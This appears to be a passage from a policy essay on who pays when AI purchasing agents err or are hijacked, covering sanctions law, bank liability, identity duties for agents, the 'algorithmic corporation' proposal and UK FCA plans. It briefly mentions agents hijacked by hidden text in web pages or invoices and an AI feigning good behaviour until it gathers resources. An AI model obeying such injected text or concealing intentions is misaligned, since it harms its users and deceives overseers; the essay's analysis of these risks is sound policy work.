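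The Treasury rarely asks for that much. For a $4,800 payment in a case that isn't egregious, its guidelines set a starting penalty of $10,000, or $2,400 if the company reports the breach itself. The Treasury then adjusts that amount for factors such as the quality of the company's checks. But each payment is a separate violation, even when one agent makes two hundred of them.

In 2019 Apple paid $466,912 to settle claims that it had done business with a blocked Slovenian app developer. Part of the problem was that Apple's screening tool hadn't matched "SIS DOO" with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. An agent that checks only for exact names would make the same mistake. It would also miss companies that aren't on the list but are blocked under US law because blocked people own half or more of them.

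If the bank catches the payment, it generally has to freeze the money rather than return it. Lena's company would then need a government licence to recover it.

Since 2022, the UK has also been able to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge. EU sanctions rules, by contrast, generally protect someone who didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking them. This raises the *Quoine* problem again, because if the agent read a news article about the supplier's owner and Lena didn't, it isn't clear what her company had cause to suspect.

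A bank that opens an account for the wrong person isn't strictly liable in the same way. Regulators mostly punish weak systems rather than single errors. In July 2025 the UK's FCA fined the digital bank Monzo £21.1 million for failings that included accepting customers who gave obviously implausible addresses, such as 10 Downing Street. Blaming an AI agent for entering the address wouldn't have helped Monzo, because the bank had a duty to check it. In the US, victims of a customer whom a bank wrongly accepted generally can't sue the bank for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, so these penalties give banks a reason to be careful but don't compensate victims.

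### Who should pay

Banks would like others to bear the loss. According to Albu, Bank of America is restricting agents until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments they authorise, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. UK Finance asks regulators to consider the responsibility of the technology companies that make the agents, though it opposes new guidance for now. Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks has warned that shopping agents are outpacing consumer protections.

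The banks have a fair point, because a bank that sees a correct password and an ordinary amount can't know that a web page has hijacked the software, and it had no say in which agent the customer chose. Albu reports that US lenders have also raised a concern besides fraud, telling regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit customers but cost banks money.

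Consumer advocates first ask who can absorb a loss. The National Consumer Law Center has long argued that Regulation E should cover people whom a fraudster tricks into paying, and a 2024 bill in Congress would have split such losses between the sending and receiving banks, much as the UK does. In the UK rule's first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in scams it covered, which is moderately encouraging. The usual objection is that customers who expect a refund take less care. This objection is stronger for agents, since a customer might turn off every approval requirement if the bank covered the resulting losses.

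Agent providers have stated their position mostly in their contracts, which put the loss on the user. Their public arguments also support this position, perhaps unintentionally. When Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's shopping assistant out of its store, Perplexity insisted that the assistant was the user's agent and had the same permissions as the user. If so, the user is also responsible for the assistant's mistakes.

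Some scholars would put more of the risk on developers. Arbel and colleagues cite a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, meaning liable for the harm it does even if they were careful. Weil is mainly worried about catastrophes, in which the victims never chose to use the system and the developer may be the only party able to make it safer. Lena, however, chose her agent and set its limit. Strict liability makes more sense for her if the agent was hijacked, which she could have done little to prevent, than if she wrote a bad instruction. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a less drastic rule. Since software has no intentions, they would judge its behavior by an objective standard of care and hold the people who build and use it to that standard.

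At a conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's report on the panel. The argument for making providers pay is probably strongest in that situation, because the provider can test the agent and stop it from spending more than the user allowed. The rule would require a reliable record of the instructions, because otherwise any customer who regretted a payment could say that the agent had misunderstood.

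Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that US federal banking agencies left agents out of their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general want Congress to make sure agents are covered. In Britain, Mills found the FCA's framework broadly sound, and the firms that responded wanted clarity about the existing rules more than new ones. But he also recommends adapting the limits of what the FCA regulates, since a general-purpose assistant can now influence people's financial decisions without falling within them. Until those limits change, a customer can take a complaint about the bank to an ombudsman, but usually not one about the company behind the assistant.

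The banks' new terms may change. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly trying to hold customers liable for what agents do. A regulator could accept a clause that makes Lena responsible for an instruction she gave but object to one that makes her pay for a hijacking she could neither see nor prevent.

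## Should agents have to prove who is behind them

A rule that makes someone pay for an agent's mistake doesn't help a victim who can't find that person. Some legal scholars want a law requiring agents to show who is behind them before they buy, pay or apply for anything. Others think existing law is enough.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Software has no legal personality, so the customer is always a human or a company, even when an agent fills in the form. Banks already have to identify that customer, and companies are usually responsible under contract and sanctions law for what their software does. A special law for agents might therefore add expense by repeating rules that already apply to people.

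Mills found a good deal of support for this view. His review drew on 140 written submissions, and no firm argued for changing the UK rules that hold senior managers accountable. He recommends that the FCA build a framework for agents on existing rules rather than create a new regime.

The argument is right about Lena's bank account but weaker in two other cases. Existing law requires only some firms to identify their customers, which leaves out domain registrars, ordinary suppliers and self-custodied wallets. And a bank that knows its customer may still not know whether a request came from that customer. In the UK, according to Mills, a firm that receives an agent's request gets no verified identity with it and has nothing to distinguish the agent from an impersonator. A new duty to identify agents would have to justify its cost mainly by closing these two gaps.

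### The argument for a legal duty

The case for a duty has five premises, most of which Arbel and colleagues defend in some form.

1. When an agent does harm, some person or company should answer for it.
2. Victims often can't find that person afterwards unless something tied the person to the agent beforehand.
3. Businesses that deal with agents can check for such a tie cheaply.
4. People who want to avoid the check can't easily take their agents elsewhere.
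5. The benefit is greater than the cost to privacy and access.

Few people deny that someone should answer for the harm an agent does, but that needn't be the person behind it. If the law made developers pay for any harm their models caused, a victim would only need to know which model was involved. With a compensation fund, nobody would need to be identified. British motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers, and a levy on agent providers could fund a similar scheme.

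A fund like that might get Lena her $4,800 back, but it wouldn't stop whoever set an agent to steal from her. Making developers pay also works badly for models that anyone can download and modify. So the first premise holds for deliberate wrongdoing, but there may be simpler ways to compensate people for honest errors. Arbel and colleagues themselves accept that punishing a user who had no practical way to prevent the harm deters nobody.

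One objection to the second premise is that agents leave plenty of traces. An agent runs on a computer that somebody owns or rents. It often uses a model through an account that somebody pays for, and it spends money that came from somewhere. There don't seem to be published figures on how often investigations have failed because nobody could tell whose agent was involved.

But following those traces takes time and usually a court order. The police may follow them for a theft of $150,000, but hiring a lawyer to do so could easily cost Lena more than she lost. Logs also expire. The premise is therefore most convincing for large numbers of small harms, and for agents that pay for everything from self-custodied wallets.

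### Cheap checks and easy exits

Arbel and colleagues expect that checking an agent's signature against an official register would take between a tenth and a third of a second. But someone also has to verify the person behind the agent, issue the credential, cancel it if a key is stolen, and deal with people the system wrongly refused. Suppose this work costs $2 per agent. If a florist's agent makes a thousand purchases, that adds a fifth of a cent to each, which the florist could easily afford. If someone starts an agent to make a single 32-cent payment, the $2 is about six times the payment.

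A harder problem is that the business must first know it is dealing with an agent. An agent that operates an ordinary browser can look like a person, and banks already struggle to tell them apart. If a shop treats all unlabelled visitors as human, an agent can avoid the duty by not labelling itself. If the shop challenges them instead, ordinary customers have to prove they are human, although Arbel and colleagues write that people who transact for themselves would face no new checks.

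The best solution is probably to base the requirement on the type of transaction. A bank or registrar would ask for proof of who is responsible whenever anyone opens an account, sends a large payment or orders thirty domains, whether or not software is involved. The business's ability to recognise an agent would then matter much less.

The fourth premise, that wrongdoers can't easily go elsewhere, is the weakest. A fraudster can download an open model, run it at home, pay from a self-custodied wallet and buy from companies in countries without the duty. He can also pass the check by recruiting someone to pose as the agent's principal. So the people who comply would mostly be people a victim could have found anyway.

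Defenders of a duty have two replies. One is that going elsewhere would put an agent at a disadvantage. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent without credentials would be "effectively unbanked" and would struggle even to buy computing power. That depends on sellers of computing power worldwide following the rule, but any seller that ignored it would gain customers.

The better reply is that once most honest agents carry a credential, a bank can treat the lack of one as a warning sign and refuse the request or look more closely. Requiring credentials would also reach people who aren't criminals but would rather not give their names, such as someone whose badly built agent keeps placing and cancelling orders. They would probably comply, and today a shop may find them hard to trace.

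### Privacy and people without papers

A person can buy a magazine with cash without revealing who they are. An agent that had to identify its principal at every step could leave a signed record of everything that person read, compared and bought.

Arbel and colleagues answer that the credential needn't show the principal's name to the shop. A shop that takes a credit card checks that the card is valid, and the issuing bank keeps the customer's details private unless a legal process forces it to hand them over. China's system for agents also hides names from shops, by splitting the information it holds between two government bodies. These designs hide Lena's identity from suppliers, but not from the issuer or a government that can compel the issuer to reveal it. If her agent shows the same number everywhere, shops can also pool their records and may work out who she is.

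A duty would also shut some people out. According to Mills, around 900,000 people in the UK have no bank account, and some of them would probably have trouble with an identity check. He points to Estonia, where 99% of citizens have a digital ID, and to India, where 99.9% of adults have a number in the Aadhaar identity system. He thinks such systems are useful because they cover nearly everyone. But India has roughly a billion adults, so the 0.1% without a number are about a million people. The UK has no universal digital ID and Mills doesn't propose one, so a British duty would start with a much larger share of people without a digital ID.

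Being shut out by an identity check will matter more if agents become the normal way to switch savings accounts or dispute a bill. Mills warns that the people who most need financial help may face the greatest barriers to getting good AI tools, and an identity check could add another. A bank branch or charity could vouch for people without documents, but someone would have to pay for that.

Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends on what the agent is doing. Lena already has to identify herself to open a bank account, so tying her agent to her reveals little more. She reveals nothing today when she buys a one-cent weather forecast, and almost nobody would gain from knowing her name. The fifth premise is plausible for the account but false for the forecast, which is a good reason not to impose the same duty on every agent.

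### Four ways to design a check

| Design | Who checks | What the record holds | Who can see it | What happens to those who don't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary industry schemes | A card network or credential issuer | The agent's key and usually the customer behind it | The scheme, and its members in part | The scheme drops the agent |
| Duty on relying parties | Each bank, shop or registrar that the law covers | The credential and the result of the check | That business, and authorities with a right to ask | The business pays a fine or shares the loss |
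| Licensed operators | A regulator checks operators, and operators check their customers | A list of operators, plus each operator's customer files | Anyone can see the list; only the operator and the authorities can see the files | The operator pays a fine or loses its licence |
| Public register | The registry | The agent's key, its owner and perhaps its spending limits | Anyone, though the registry could withhold the owner's name | Businesses refuse the agent |

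Voluntary schemes already exist, and the companies that run them can change them quickly. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why these schemes won't be enough. Some victims never chose to deal with an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. Agents can present false credentials. Sometimes the buyer and seller both want to stay anonymous. Other people would rather not ask who is behind an agent, because nobody can blame them for what they didn't know.

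The last two are good reasons for a law. The pedestrian is a weaker example, because she needs something like a number plate, and a duty to show a credential when buying something wouldn't help her either.

Mills makes the more practical complaint that the family of standards from shopping and payments doesn't work with the one from companies' internal login systems. Each platform decides who bears a loss and how a customer cancels an agent's authority. Small firms may have to satisfy several platforms, which favours big firms.

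**A duty on relying parties** to check who is behind an agent would build on the checks these firms already do on people, and the law could limit it to risky transactions. Arbel and colleagues suggest making a business that fails to check jointly liable for the harm. That would make banks careful, but it might also make them refuse agents altogether, since they lose little by turning one away. Some customers would then go back to sharing their passwords.

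**Licensing operators** would give a regulator far fewer firms to watch, and an operator, unlike a shop, can stop an agent. Licensing suits the bookkeeping service that runs agents for hundreds of clients. But when Lena runs her agent on the office laptop, her company is the operator. Requiring a licence for every laptop would be absurd, and exempting people who run their own agents would also exempt a fraudster who runs one at home.

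A public register could record an agent's authority as well as its owner. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, an entry might show that an agent can commit its company to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A supplier's software would reject anything beyond those limits, without anyone having to ask what the company had told the agent in private.

This would prevent many arguments about authority, but it could weaken the buyer's bargaining position. If Harbor Paper can see that Lena's agent may spend $10,000, it knows how far it can push the price. The registry could return only yes or no for a proposed amount, but a supplier could still find the limit by trying different amounts. Someone would also need to check the registry's entries. Anyone can join the blockchain registries of agents without a check, and few of their entries lead to a working service.

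For bank accounts and large payments, a limited duty on relying parties seems the best place to start, perhaps with licences for firms that run agents for other people. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for any AI that acts in public, but even they describe a lighter version that covers only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

### How an algorithmic corporation would work

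The most developed version of the public register is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which Arbel and colleagues propose. Humans own it and AIs run it. If Lena formed one, it would go roughly like this:

1. Lena registers as the owner and puts in $5,000. If she sells the A-corp later, the sale takes effect only when the register records it.
2. The A-corp gets a unique number and a key pair. The public key goes on the register, and an AI manager receives the private key.
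3. The manager gives other AIs tokens with narrower powers. One may only compare prices, and another may spend up to $100.
4. When one of these AIs places an order, the supplier's software checks the signature against the register and the order against the token's limits.
5. If both checks succeed, the A-corp has placed the order. Without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing.

The A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its agents couldn't access the rest of Lena's money, and every order would leave a signed record traceable to the manager's key and to Lena.

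Lena could get some of this today by putting $5,000 into an ordinary company and giving its agent a mandate. An A-corp adds the rule that a valid certificate settles whether the company acted. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee went beyond the job, but an A-corp can't argue this about its AIs because the law wouldn't recognise them as separate actors. That is good for suppliers but hard on owners, because if hidden text in an invoice tricks the manager into signing an order, the order presumably stands.

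The rule works less well for harm that doesn't need anybody's agreement. A supplier can insist on a certificate before it ships paper, but an intruder can get into a badly secured router without showing one. Read literally, the rule would mean that an A-corp whose agents broke into a network without showing the certificate had done nothing. Arbel and colleagues can't want that, since they expect A-corps to pay for the harm they cause. Much as they do now, investigators would have to show by other means whose agents they were, perhaps by finding out who bought the computing power.

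### Would it shield the owner?

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, so an owner would normally lose only what she had put in. Suppose Lena's agent orders $48,000 of paper instead of $4,800. Today her company would probably owe the whole amount. If an A-corp with $5,000 had placed the order, the seller, Harbor Paper, might recover only $5,000.

They argue that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't deter anyone. They also rely on existing exceptions, which let a court make an owner pay if she underfunded the company, used it for fraud, mixed its money with her own or told it to do the harmful thing. They want courts to apply these exceptions aggressively to A-corps, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

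Limited liability does little harm to Harbor Paper, which can ask for payment before it ships. A stranger whose network the agent breaks into can't protect himself in advance this way, and would have to persuade a court after the loss that one of the exceptions applied. An owner could also spread her agents over ten A-corps with very little money in each. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and capital costs to discourage this, but forming an ordinary company in Wyoming costs only about $100. Compulsory insurance, or minimum capital that rises with what the agents may do, would protect strangers better.

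The proposal may also be further from existing law than Arbel and colleagues suggest. They call the step from the Wyoming and Tennessee laws on software-governed organizations "modest", but Wyoming now requires a human to control such a company, and a US bank would ask for the name of a human who controls the A-corp. Lena would probably have to name herself, even though the point of an A-corp is that she doesn't run it.

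Some objections to A-corps are about AI in general. For example, an AI might behave well only until it had enough resources to misbehave, and an A-corp would give it a legal way to collect them. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would want resources anyway, and that a court can see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They add that prosperous A-corps would have reasons to help stop a rogue one, but this is a guess, since no A-corps exist.

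Another worry is that AIs could come to control much of the economy. Proponents of A-corps reply that the profits might otherwise go to a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps or ban them from critical sectors. The second reply assumes that governments would still be able to do this, which people who have this worry doubt.

### What UK regulators plan

The UK has the most detailed official discussion of the question so far. Mills found in July 2026 that the UK doesn't define agent identity, doesn't require anyone to verify an agent, and has no registry of agent operators. He lists identity as one of six "building blocks" that agents in finance need.

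| Building block | What is missing or needed |
|---|---|
| Data | Each provider holds part of a customer's finances, in its own format |
| Identity | A link from a verified human to the agent and to what it did |
| Authorisation and delegation | A standard way to give an agent limited authority across several firms, and to take it back |
| Payments | Rules that don't assume a human approves each payment |
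| Liability | A clear answer to who pays when an outside agent causes a loss |
| Supervision and audit | A record of what the agent did, on what authority and with what result |

The blocks depend on each other. Mills points out that if a bank can't tell who would bear a loss, it will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step, even if it knows whose agent it is dealing with. Identifying agents would therefore not be enough to let them work alone.

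He recommends that the FCA lead work on a trusted framework for agents, and sets out four routes:

- a protocol that firms would have to follow when they build agents
- standards within Open Finance, the FCA's program for letting customers share their financial data between firms
- principles that the FCA would develop with regulators abroad
- a protocol for the whole economy, which might go beyond the FCA's powers

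Mills prefers Open Finance because many firms will take part in it anyway. He admits that it may develop more slowly than AI, in which case agents could be handling people's savings and insurance before common standards exist.

*UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in October that the FCA planned a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer set out the plan in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The framework's four topics overlap heavily with the six blocks.

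The FCA followed this on 24 November with guidance for firms, technology providers and social media platforms, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

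This resembles a mild duty on relying parties, but each firm has to work out its own approach. One bank could ask for a signed credential and another could ask the customer, so Lena's agent might need a different kind of proof at each. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint", which will bring together firms, technology providers and policymakers and might produce a more uniform approach.

The guidance also includes part of the licensing design. An agent provider may need FCA authorisation if its product makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, and Albu reports that a provider can't avoid this by calling itself a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a product may come to need authorisation as the company gives it new abilities. Separate advice tells consumers that they can approve each transaction or set limits in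 advance.

Guidance on existing payment law may not be enough. Payment Expert (2026) notes that UK payment rules require the customer's explicit consent, and that it is unclear how the provisions for standing authorities apply to an agent that acts on its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks regulators may create agent credentials, in which the customer links an agent once and the agent then presents a token limited in time and scope. According to another law firm, Burges Salmon, the Bank of England has suggested that autonomous agents might need their own rules, as well as kill switches to stop them from harming the whole market.

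### The US, the EU, Singapore and the international standard

US financial regulators have updated their identity rules this year, but neither FinCEN's September answers on digital credentials nor its November proposal on company ownership deals with agents. The standards agency NIST has begun work on agent identity, which could give banks something to use but wouldn't require them to.

Mills writes that the EU is addressing agent authorisation through its AI Act and its payments reform. That seems to overstate the role of the AI Act, which mainly regulates AI systems according to their risk. The Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but that doesn't help a bank identify whose agent has filled in its form. Like the UK rule, the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation leaves the question about software open.

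In July, Singapore's financial regulator and its industry partners published a model in which a financial firm checks an agent's identity, its authority and the firm's own risk limits before each action. These checks are close to what a duty on relying parties would require.

The international standard could matter most for people who would take their agents to another country. The Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 10 doesn't mention software either, but the Task Force could explain that when software applies for an account, the bank must identify whoever instructed it and confirm that they gave the instruction. Countries would then have a reason to write the same check into their own laws. The recommendation applies to financial institutions, so it would not cover an ordinary supplier.
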